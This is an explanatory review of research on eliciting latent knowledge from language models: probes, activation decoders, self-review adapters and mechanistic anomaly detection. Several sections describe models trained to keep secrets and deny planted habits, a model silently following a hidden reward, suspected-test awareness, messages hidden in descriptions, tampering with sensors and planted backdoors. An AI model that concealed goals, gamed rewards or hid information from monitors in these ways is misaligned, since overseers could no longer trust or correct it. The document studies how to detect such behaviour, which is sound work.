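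Researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The rest differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even on arguments whose logical structure was absent from the probe's training data.

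Villuri and colleagues then measured the margin, which is the score the model gives to "YES" minus the score it gives to "NO" before it answers. The margin was above zero in all 1,200 cases, so the model always answered YES. But the margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887 obtained without training a probe.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. Every valid conclusion scores higher than every invalid one, so the AUC is 1. But all four margins are above the threshold of zero, so the model answers YES each time. Subtracting 3.5 from every margin makes all four answers correct and leaves the AUC at 1, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

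In the real model, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. Moving the threshold by a single amount, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin gave the same accuracy without labels, because half of the conclusions were valid. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect, mostly by moving the margins back toward the threshold.

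| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one for another mundane reason: 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO.

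The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for the smallest model and about 0.01 for the others. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge was therefore present in the model's output scores, and only the small remainder needed access to the activations. The margin is itself a linear readout of the last layer, since the model computes each word's score as a weighted sum of its final activations. This makes it the simplest kind of translator, and it is already part of the model. Villuri and colleagues recommend comparing the probe with the margin before claiming to have found hidden knowledge.

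If the margin had been near 0.5 while the probe did well, the model would have computed the answer without passing it on to its output. A linear probe would have had nothing to find if both had been near 0.5. To check that their comparison could detect that second case, the researchers asked the smallest model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On long paths, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the probe found information that the margin missed, scoring 0.70 to the margin's 0.59.

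The probe's 0.964 overstates how well the model checks logic. A probe scored 0.817 when the model saw the conclusion without premises, because a sentence with an added "not" often sounds implausible. When the invalid conclusion instead swapped two roles in the sentence, the score without premises fell to 0.592, while the score with premises was still 0.915. In a repeat of the test with conclusions that the models wrote themselves, ten visible features of the answer, including its length and format, matched or beat the probes, so the probes' success in that setting was not evidence of hidden knowledge.

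These results come from artificial tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they don't account for every earlier result. Gekhman and colleagues also compared a probe with output probabilities and found a substantial gap on factual questions. They scored only the order of the candidate answers to each question, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the gap. When Cooney trained models to lie, both output probabilities and probes became much less useful.

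A misplaced threshold is also a different failure from the one ELK describes. If a reporter for the SmartVault is a human simulator, its margin is high whenever the footage would convince a viewer. Undetectable tampering therefore gets a higher margin than clumsy tampering, and changing the threshold cannot correct that order.

### A definition that fits every fact

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, make linear readouts the definition of latent knowledge. Let *h(y)* be a layer's activations when the model reads a question followed by the candidate answer *y*, and let *y\** be the right answer. On their definition, the model has latent knowledge of the fact if it answers wrongly but, for some layer, there is a linear function *φ* with

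*φ(h(y\*)) > φ(h(y))* for every wrong answer *y*

The trouble is that *φ* may be different for each fact. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, with activations *a* for the right one and *b* for the wrong one. Let *φ(h) = (a − b) · h*. Then

*φ(a) − φ(b) = (a − b) · (a − b) = ‖a − b‖²*

which is positive whenever *a* and *b* differ at all. With four candidates, a suitable *φ* exists unless *a* lies inside the triangle formed by the three wrong answers, which is very unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions. So the model has latent knowledge of practically every fact it gets wrong, and so does a network with random weights. If we reverse the sign of *φ* in the first example, the wrong answer wins, so the same test would equally credit the model with knowing a falsehood. Choosing a new function for each fact is like writing a new table for each run of Putnam's rock.

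MechELK adds a causal test. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that differ between the right answer and the wrong ones, keeps those that make the right answer more probable when strengthened, and adds them to the model's activations. Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 78.5% for CCS. But the algorithm as written takes the right answer as an input. Pushing a model towards an answer the researcher already has doesn't show that the model knew it, and the same procedure might push it towards a wrong one. The reported averages are also unreliable, because they don't match the six results in the paper's main table, which average 83.4% for MechELK and 74.0% for CCS.

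A definition like this would have to use the same *φ* for many facts and test it on facts that weren't used to choose it. CCS and the probes for quirky models meet that condition, so their failures could be informative.

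## What changes when the interpreter is itself a language model?

A truth probe answers one question, which researchers choose before they train it. If the owner of the SmartVault also wants to know where the thief went, somebody has to collect labels for that question and train another probe. The reporter that Christiano and colleagues describe answers any question in words. Activation decoders, which are language models that researchers train to describe another model's activations or answer questions about them, are much closer to this reporter than probes are.

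Language model decoders also make the complexity problem worse. A decoder has billions of weights, where a linear probe has thousands, and unlike the probe it has already learned facts about the world, usually from much the same text as the target, the network it is supposed to interpret. Suppose the target reads a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and the decoder receives its activations along with the question "Which country is this in?" If the decoder answers "France", it may have found the country in the activations, or it may have found only the tower's name and supplied the country from its own training. The second case resembles Aaronson's suspicion that a chess player who consults a waterfall does all the thinking himself, and the answer then doesn't show whether the target represented the country at all.

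### How a decoder learns to read

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) uses ordinary training to teach a language model, the decoder, to answer questions about a target model's activations. A commercial language model first writes a prompt that gives the target some characteristic, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, along with questions about that characteristic and the correct answers. The target processes the prompt as part of a conversation, and the researchers record its activations at one layer. They insert these activations into the decoder and add a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Training adjusts the decoder's weights so that it gives the written answer. In some examples the decoder gets only activations from later in the conversation, so it has to infer the instruction from its effects on those activations.

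The correct answers all describe something stated in the prompt. A decoder can therefore do well on these questions by recovering the prompt's wording, so good scores don't show that it can read anything else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists how well the decoder's learning generalises among the method's technical challenges.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. Their decoder, called an oracle, is a copy of the target with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training changes while the original weights stay fixed. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a row of placeholders and a question. Let *v* be one of the target's activation vectors and *h* the oracle's own activations at a placeholder. Early in the oracle's computation, the researchers replace *h* with

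*h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖*

This scales *v* to the length of *h*, so the oracle can accept vectors from any layer and even differences between the activations of two models.

The training data combine the LatentQA conversations with seven sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In a third task, the oracle receives between one and 20 consecutive activations and has to write up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that came just before or after them. This task needs no human labels, so any text can supply examples. The three tasks together use about a million examples. For a target with 8 billion parameters, training took only ten hours on a high-end chip.

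### Secrets with known answers

Researchers can't grade a decoder on facts they don't know, so they plant secrets in models and test whether the decoder finds them. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds of model that keep secrets. The first kind consists of 20 models that play Taboo. Each gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it, and the word doesn't appear in that model's training data. The second kind has learned to answer as if the user were a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The third kind receives an ordinary question along with an extra instruction in a simple code, and follows the instruction without revealing it.

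Karvonen and colleagues asked each model for its secret, recorded its activations while it gave a harmless reply, and then asked the oracle one direct question. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any model with a secret. It identified the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It scored 59% on the coded instructions, compared with 52%, and also beat the earlier internal methods on gender.

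However, one of the strongest methods used only prompting, without looking inside the models. Cywiński and colleagues had the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting from words like "The secret is", and this was the best prompting method for all three kinds of secret. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle matched or beat prompting on two of the three. Prompting may have succeeded because the models had learned to hide the secret only in their own replies. It works because the model can already state the secret. It would not help with a human simulator, which has no better answer for prompting to elicit.

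In a fourth test, the researchers trained models to give bad advice on one subject, such as risky investments, and gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after this training. An auditing system that used the oracle's descriptions could usually identify the subject. It did about as well as one that used a specialised method that needs separate tuning for each task, and slightly better than prompting.

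The oracle's weakness is that it answers even when it has found nothing. Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty, and they report that it often guesses wrong.

### What the decoder already knew

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested where such answers come from. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

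They started with questions from earlier studies. For example, the target might read a text that mentions the United States, and the decoder has to name the country's currency. Other questions concern athletes' sports and the makers of products. Besides a LatentQA decoder, they tested Patchscopes, an older method that inserts a single activation into a model that hasn't been trained to read it. In their no-access baseline, an ordinary copy of the model received the text and the question but no activations.

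| Reader | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

The decoder did no better with the activations than with the text. Both models learned facts such as the currency of the United States in training, so a correct answer to these questions could come from the target's activations or from the decoder's own training. The result therefore doesn't prove that the decoder ignored the information in the activations.

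The next experiment tested whether a decoder could take the second route when it sees only activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the activations that text had produced. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model. Averaged over the six kinds of question, the Llama model was right 64% of the time, the same as the decoder. Reconstruction worked less well from a single activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this shortcut as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, since a model that reconstructs the surrounding text can score as well as one that reads the target's state. Karvonen's task of predicting nearby words directly trains an oracle to do this kind of reconstruction.

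To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues needed facts that the target had learned and the decoder hadn't. They invented people, wrote biographies giving each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on the biographies. The target then processed text about a person, and the decoder had to output that person's attributes. In the first version, the attributes fit the name, so somebody with a Japanese name would probably come from Japan. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, they made up both the names and attributes. The table gives averages over the six attributes.

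| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Attributes shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Everything made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did well only where it could guess from the name. (Patchscopes' 12% is inflated because the method produces an answer for every layer of the decoder and counts any correct one.) Even when the decoder read activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers agreed more often with the original facts than with the shuffled ones. Its answers reflected what people with such names usually like rather than what the target had learned.

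Li and colleagues then trained the decoder itself on made-up people. It averaged 24% on people who were held out from its training but whom the target had learned about. It averaged 27% on names from its own training, even though the target had learned nothing about them and a faithful decoder would have had nothing to report. The two tests differed in what the decoder had learned, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but the second is clear evidence that a decoder can present information from its own training as if it came from the target.

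Karvonen and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their version of the shuffled test. Their oracle was trained only on the original model, so it couldn't have memorised the biographies. It gave the right attribute about 14% of the time with open models, compared with 5% for an untrained reader, and 35% of the time with Claude Haiku 3.5. Most attributes belonged to only a few of the 100 people, so guessing can't easily explain the 35%. The oracle may not be the only reason for the low scores with open models. Those target models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but scored near chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activations may not have encoded the facts reliably. Together, the two studies suggest that decoders can sometimes read knowledge they lack from a target's activations, but are much worse at this than at guessing.

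### Rebuilding the activation from the description

LatentQA and the oracles need right answers to train on, at least for their question-answering tasks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the right answers with a test. One language model, the verbaliser *V*, receives an activation vector *h* and writes a description. A second, the reconstructor *R*, sees only the description and has to produce *h* again. The loss is the average of

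*‖h − R(V(h))‖²*

The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, start both models as copies of the target, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer that *h* comes from. Without further training the verbaliser writes nonsense, so they first train it to produce Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to *h*, and train the reconstructor to predict the activation from the summary. After that, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, several for each activation, and learns to favour those from which the reconstructor gets closest to *h*. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, paired with their activations. A penalty also helps keep the descriptions readable.

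The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance in the activations that the reconstructions account for. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone give 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also become more informative about things the researchers can check, such as a user's occupation, which the model could infer from the conversation.

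The reconstruction test penalises a description unrelated to the activation, but not one that describes the input. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's early layers, so if the verbaliser could recover and quote the whole input, the reconstructor could probably recompute the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score well on all five of their quantitative evaluations, which they use to compare versions of their method.

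The method resembles the entries in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest that rewarded a reporter for being useful to a second AI. It could fail in the same way, with messages hidden in the wording of the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the wording carries little hidden information.

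A message hidden in the choice of a false story would survive paraphrase and translation, however. A substantial share of the claims in the descriptions are false, and that share doesn't fall during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text never mentioned. When the researchers deleted single claims, losing a true one harmed reconstruction more on average than losing a false one, but losing a false claim related to the subject did more harm than losing an unrelated one. Some false claims therefore seem to help the reconstructor. They needn't be a code, since a wrong but related name may be the closest the verbaliser can get to what the activation represents. Still, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, and the researchers advise trusting broad themes, especially those that recur over several neighbouring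 tokens.

They also tested descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at one token, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activations at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and the edit worked better than a change in a random direction. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, this is decent evidence that the model's choice depended on something the description captured. In a similar experiment, they tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and succeeded about half the time.

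The hardest claim to check is that the descriptions reveal when a model suspects a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe the suspicion, so they checked whether the descriptions mentioned it more often when they expected the model to be suspicious. The descriptions mentioned it more often for test conversations than for real ones, and more often for artificial prompts than for more realistic rewrites. However, a verbaliser that recovered the text and classified it as a test would show the same pattern. Two of 50 transcripts from real programming work were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. A third comparison is more convincing because the researchers steered the model's activations directly instead of changing the prompt, and the descriptions again changed as expected.

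### An oracle that stopped saying "leaf"

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training a decoder on the model it will report on can make it worse at finding what it should find. The owner of the SmartVault would naturally train a reporter this way, on the predictor it will report on.

They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then used Karvonen's training tasks to train a separate oracle on activations from each copy and from the original model. The table shows how often the oracles named the secret word of copies trained only on a cooperative version of the game.

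| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" copy could still find "moon" in another copy, but often missed "leaf". When one model kept both words secret, the "leaf" and "moon" oracles each mostly missed their own word. The effect was smaller and less consistent for models trained to refuse all requests for the word.

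The high scores at the top of the table partly reflect an easy test. Some of the activations came from replies in which the model was giving a hint, and an oracle that recovers the text of a good hint can solve the puzzle from it, as any other player could. This shortcut can't explain the difference between the three kinds of oracle, since all of them were tested on the same hints.

The secret word seems to reach the oracle's activations but not its answer. A linear probe on a late layer of the oracle could still pick the word from the five far more often than chance. The probe might have detected which copy the activations came from rather than the word itself, a possibility that Bersia and Gaintseva raise about similar probes on the copies. Their better evidence is that the oracle gave the right word a much higher probability when they switched off the adapter's changes in layers 18 to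 23 only.

A likely reason is that the "leaf" copy's activations carry some trace of "leaf" throughout the oracle's training, while the right answers are about something else, so learning to ignore the trace lowers the loss. The same could happen to a reporter if the predictor constantly tracks some fact that the labels never cover. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by training on the original model and only then reading the altered copies, but this requires an earlier model without the secret.

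### Asking the model about itself

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) don't use a separate decoder. They train an adapter that stays off while a model answers the user. They then switch the adapter on, add a line telling the model to review its answer honestly, and have the model write a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". The review can't affect the answer, because the model wrote the answer with the adapter off.

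The training labels have to come from a reviewer with more information than a reader of the answer has. Otherwise, the easiest thing for the adapter to learn is to imitate that reader. Dietz and colleagues recognised this version of the human simulator problem. They gave the model each task twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions designed to provoke a fault such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote the reviews with access to both sets of instructions and both answers. However, the adapter could still learn to predict what this better-informed reviewer would write.

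The method was tested on a version of Llama 3.3 70B deliberately trained to have certain habits. The model had learned that a fictional flaw in its training rewards odd behaviour, such as mentioning countries' populations for no reason, and had also learned never to admit this.

| Reviewer | Flagged answers with a planted habit | Passed clean answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, adapter off | 0% | 100% | 50% |
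| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model itself, adapter on | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The paper's summary compares 96% overall accuracy with a baseline near 0%, but the model that denied everything was right on half the answers. Ordinary Llama, the no-access baseline, found nearly half of the planted habits just by reading, without any training as a reviewer. A fairer baseline would give ordinary Llama the same adapter training and have it review the other model's answers.

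The reviews are stronger evidence than the scores because many name the fictional flaw, which an outside reader could not know about. The model often listed its planted habits even when the conversation was empty, which shows that the knowledge is in its weights. But this also means that a review of a particular answer may not draw on how the model produced it. The model could use that knowledge to recognise a planted habit when it reads its answer, and report it.

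Dietz and colleagues tried to separate the effect of self-knowledge from that of shortcuts using Gemma, a smaller model. When they swapped the instructions attached to Gemma's answers, so that its activations no longer matched its original reasoning, the accuracy of its reviews fell by 9.2 points. When they trained Gemma on another model's answers, about which it had no inside knowledge, the same swap lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. They attribute the remaining 4.7 points to what Gemma knew about its own reasoning, and call the estimate approximate. By that estimate, shortcuts accounted for about as much of the drop as self-knowledge did.

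### Facts that don't come in words

The adapter trained on some kinds of misbehaviour usually detected others too, but it did very badly on invented statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model which flatters a user represents what it is doing, while a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. If so, there is nothing for an honest review to report. Alternatively, the model may represent the difference between real and invented figures in a form that the adapter hadn't learned to put into words. Poor reviews are consistent with both explanations.

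The same ambiguity affects any decoder trained on correct answers. People can label a fact only if they know it and can put it into words. For other facts, the decoder has to generalise from the labelled ones, and a decoder that always answers will give fluent answers here too. Christiano and colleagues would accept "something beyond your understanding" as an answer, but the decoder would still need training on when to give it.

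Reconstruction needs no labels and in principle rewards the verbaliser for mentioning anything the activation contains, but the reward for a rare fact can be tiny. Suppose that 1% of plans involve hidden tampering, and that tampering moves the activation by as much as activations typically differ from their average. The difference between plans with and without tampering then accounts for 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1%, of the variance. A verbaliser that never mentioned tampering would lose at most about one percentage point of variance explained, while the best verbalisers so far leave 20 to 40 points unexplained. It would gain far more by describing the footage well.

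## Can tampering be detected without translating the network?

Probes and activation decoders have to turn whatever the predictor represents about tampering into an answer that people can read. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes skipping that step. Overseers collect trusted examples, in which the diamond looked safe because it was safe, and find out why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond on them. When the predictor makes the same forecast for a new plan, they check whether it does so for the same reason, and reject the plan if it doesn't.

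Suppose the predictor works like a detailed physics simulation. On the trusted examples, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that stays put. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but now because the thief matched the fake to the original. If he tampers with the camera instead, light from the pedestal no longer produces the picture. ARC argues that even an atom-by-atom replica would fail the check, because a diamond normally keeps its shape when disturbances are too weak to change it, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happened to leave everything as it was.

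Mechanistic anomaly detection flags unusual processing inside the network, while ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs. An ordinary-looking plan can therefore fail the mechanistic check, and a strange one can pass.

The method could avoid the difficulty of building a direct translator because nobody has to identify which of the predictor's activations represent "diamond" or "thief". It also has no reporter that could become a human simulator, so the bad reporters that defeat complexity penalties don't arise in the same form. However, the overseers learn only that something is wrong with a plan, not where the diamond went.

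### Which reasons are normal?

A real network may have many reasons for the same forecast, and the trusted examples may include a little tampering that nobody noticed. ARC first considers a simple case in which the reasons don't overlap. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Reason the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted examples |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% |
| A locked door stops the thief | 4.99% |
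| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.01% |

The overseers don't know which reason is bad, but they are confident that bad reasons account for less than a small share *ε* of the trusted examples, say 0.1%. They call a set of reasons plausibly good if it accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of those examples, here 99.9%. Every plausibly good set must include the first two reasons but can leave out the third. A new plan passes only if every plausibly good set accounts for its forecast. A plan that relies on the locked door therefore passes, while one that relies on tampering fails because the set containing only the first two reasons doesn't account for its forecast.

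The test can also reject harmless plans. If the locked door could have any of 1,000 equally common kinds of lock, each kind would account for about 0.005% of the examples, and a plausibly good set could leave out any one of them. ARC considers such false alarms manageable because overseers can choose cleaner examples and a smaller *ε*, or have the AI propose plans that rely on the usual reasons in the usual proportions.

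What counts as a reason matters much more. If "the locked door stops the thief, except in this plan" is allowed, then for every plan, some plausibly good set of reasons will fail to account for it, and the test will reject them all. ARC therefore wants reasons to be chosen like terms from a sum, with no freedom to pick out individual cases. Putnam's rock raised the same difficulty, because its table could have a separate row for every moment.

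A more serious problem is that the SmartVault is supposed to find defences nobody has thought of. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, an effective new defence and a hacked camera are equally abnormal reasons for the diamond to look safe. ARC thinks this may be impossible to fix with a single sensor, but suggests a remedy with two, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond.

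On the trusted examples, the camera and plate agree because both respond to the same diamond. They still agree for that reason when a new defence keeps the diamond safe. If a thief tampers with the sensors, an explanation can account for each reading separately (he faked the picture and put a weight on the plate) without using the normal reason for their agreement. The overseers would therefore require an explanation to account for each reading on the new plan, and check whether it must then also account for the agreement. ARC set this idea aside until it had a precise notion of explanation to test it with.

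### Estimates that can be revised

Proofs are too demanding to serve as explanations here. Nobody expects to prove that a large network will forecast a stable diamond whenever one is present. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look instead for a formal version of the rough arguments that mathematicians use when they can't find a proof. These heuristic arguments rely on a default guess. If we know nothing about how *X* and *Y* are related, we estimate the average of their product as

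*E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]*

and revise the estimate if we later notice a connection.

For example, a number near *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If neighbouring numbers were prime independently of each other, there would be roughly *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs of consecutive numbers up to *N* that are both prime, or about 5,200 up to a million. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

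The revision can also take several steps. Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe a small circuit with three random input bits. The default estimate of the chance that it outputs 1 is 30/64, and the true chance is 2/8. The following circuit has those values. Gate A is on if *z₁* and *z₃* differ and at least one of *z₁* and *z₂* is 1. Gate B is on if *z₁* and *z₃* differ and at least one of *z₂* and *z₃* is 1. The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one gate is on.

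| What we have noticed | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 | 47% |
| Both gates need *z₁* and *z₃* to differ | 1/2 × (3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4) | 19% |
| When they differ, exactly one gate is on if *z₂* is 0, and both are if it is 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 25% |

Each gate in the first row is on when both of its conditions hold. Their chances are 1/2 and 3/4, so the gate is on with probability 3/8. Running the circuit on random inputs would also give a figure near 25%, but it wouldn't reveal the connections between the gates, which the overseers need. If two cameras were independent, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for them to always agree in a forecast, so an explanation has to include what makes them agree.

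Christiano and colleagues want a general procedure that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns the best estimate given those arguments. They list six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but know of no procedure that has all six. Their best attempt sometimes gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

A biased choice of arguments could make even a good procedure less accurate. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. Someone proves that *A* is 1, so we raise the estimate to 1. If *B* and *C* are both −1, the sum is −1, and a valid argument has moved our estimate further from the true value. An untrusted AI that chose which arguments to present could exploit this, so the explanation of the SmartVault's predictor shouldn't come from a system with an interest in the verdict.

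### How large is an explanation?

In *Competing with sampling*, which covers its work in 2025, the Alignment Research Center accepts that an explanation of a network may be as complex as the network itself. It allows the explanation's length to grow in proportion to the number of weights. An algorithm would read the explanation, so people wouldn't have to understand it.

Complexity is less of a problem for an explanation than for a reporter. Under a complexity penalty, the direct translator has to be simpler than a human simulator, but an explanation only has to require a reasonable amount of computation relative to the predictor. Christiano hoped for the same bound on the translator. ARC conjectures that an algorithm could build the explanation alongside the network during training, using at most a constant multiple of the computation used for training. If it took as much computation as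 the training itself, the total would double, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding catastrophe.

Allowing so much room brings back the risk that the reader supplies the answer. In ARC's first version of the conjecture, an explanation could meet every formal requirement by stating the quantity the algorithm was supposed to estimate. ARC now requires one explanation to support good estimates across many randomly chosen settings, too many for it to list the answers. Several explanations may still fit the same network, as they do in causal tests, and ARC has no formal definition of the "mechanistic" reasoning it wants.

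The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks an explanation of manageable size always exists. It relies on a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. A circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, about 1,000 of those inputs would give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet if the circuit flips every bit, none do, for the obvious reason that the final zeros become ones.

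The conjecture is that some fast checking program can recognise such reasons in general. For every circuit with the property, a reasonably short piece of advice would make the program accept it, while for 99% of random circuits no advice would. If 99% became 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim in complexity theory that most experts reject. ARC hasn't proved the 99% version. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows only that a slightly weakened form, together with an extra assumption, would imply much stronger forms. ARC says that a refutation might lead it to stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense. A proof wouldn't solve ELK, because it would show that the advice exists but not how to find it or whether it distinguishes a real diamond from a picture of one.

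ARC also proposed a test that doesn't involve a diamond. An attacker plants a backdoor in a network by training it to behave normally on clean data but produce large outputs on inputs with a secret trigger. A defender who has the clean data sees a new input that produces a large output and must decide whether the backdoor caused it. The test is hardest if the defender has to commit to a method before the attacker plants the backdoor. ARC expects the defender's task to be far easier than finding a backdoor without seeing the trigger.

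Scrambling a program to hide how it works could disguise a human simulator, and it also limits any such defence. According to Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, if somebody could scramble a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. This is one reason ARC wants to watch training and record each new structure as it forms, which an overseer who receives only the finished predictor can't do.

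### Flagging Bob

No one has yet produced a formal explanation of a large trained network, so experiments have used simpler signals. An early benchmark, from *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering* (Roger and colleagues, 2023), closely resembled the SmartVault. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes it as a set of generated stories with questions about them. Each question has a true answer and a "measurement" produced by a fallible rule. Researchers train on a trusted set where the two agree, and a classifier must then detect false measurements elsewhere.

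Johnston and colleagues worked at EleutherAI, which created the quirky models. These models answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes strong early results in telling the two behaviors apart without labels. Johnston and colleagues suspected that the detectors were partly just responding to the name, since every trusted prompt contained "Alice". They therefore used 16 names for characters who answer correctly and 16 for those who follow the faulty rule. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with 12 different names of each kind. In nearly every task they compared, adding names made detection no easier, and often much harder.

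A typical detector measures how far a new prompt's activations *h* lie from the trusted ones. If *μ* is the average of the trusted activations and *Σ* their covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance is

*d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]*

Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the trusted activations vary in each direction. If their standard deviation is 10 along one of two independent directions and 1 along the other, moving 5 units gives a distance of 0.5 along the first and 5 along the second. Other detectors estimated how much the model's answer depended on each of its parts, which is closer to testing for the reason behind an answer.

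Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each task. They evaluated the detectors by AUC, which here is the chance that a random Bob-like prompt gets a higher anomaly score than a random Alice-like one.

| Detector, averaged over tasks | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between activations (Mahalanobis) | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Dependence of the answer on parts of the model (local outlier factor) | 0.85 | 0.73 |
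| Best detector that also used unlabelled test prompts | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so these detectors carry real information. The last row assumes that overseers have already collected examples from the situations they worry about, which is no help in catching a theft the first time. The averages also hide large differences between tasks:

| Task (average over detectors, with the best in brackets) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
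|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Llama had learned Bob's rule for both populations and sentiment, so there was something to detect in both tasks. The population task was unusually difficult because the correct answer was almost always "true" on the easy questions and "false" on the hard ones, but this doesn't explain the poor detection on sentiment. On three other tasks, Llama hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on the test questions, so poor detection there is only weak evidence about the quality of the detectors.

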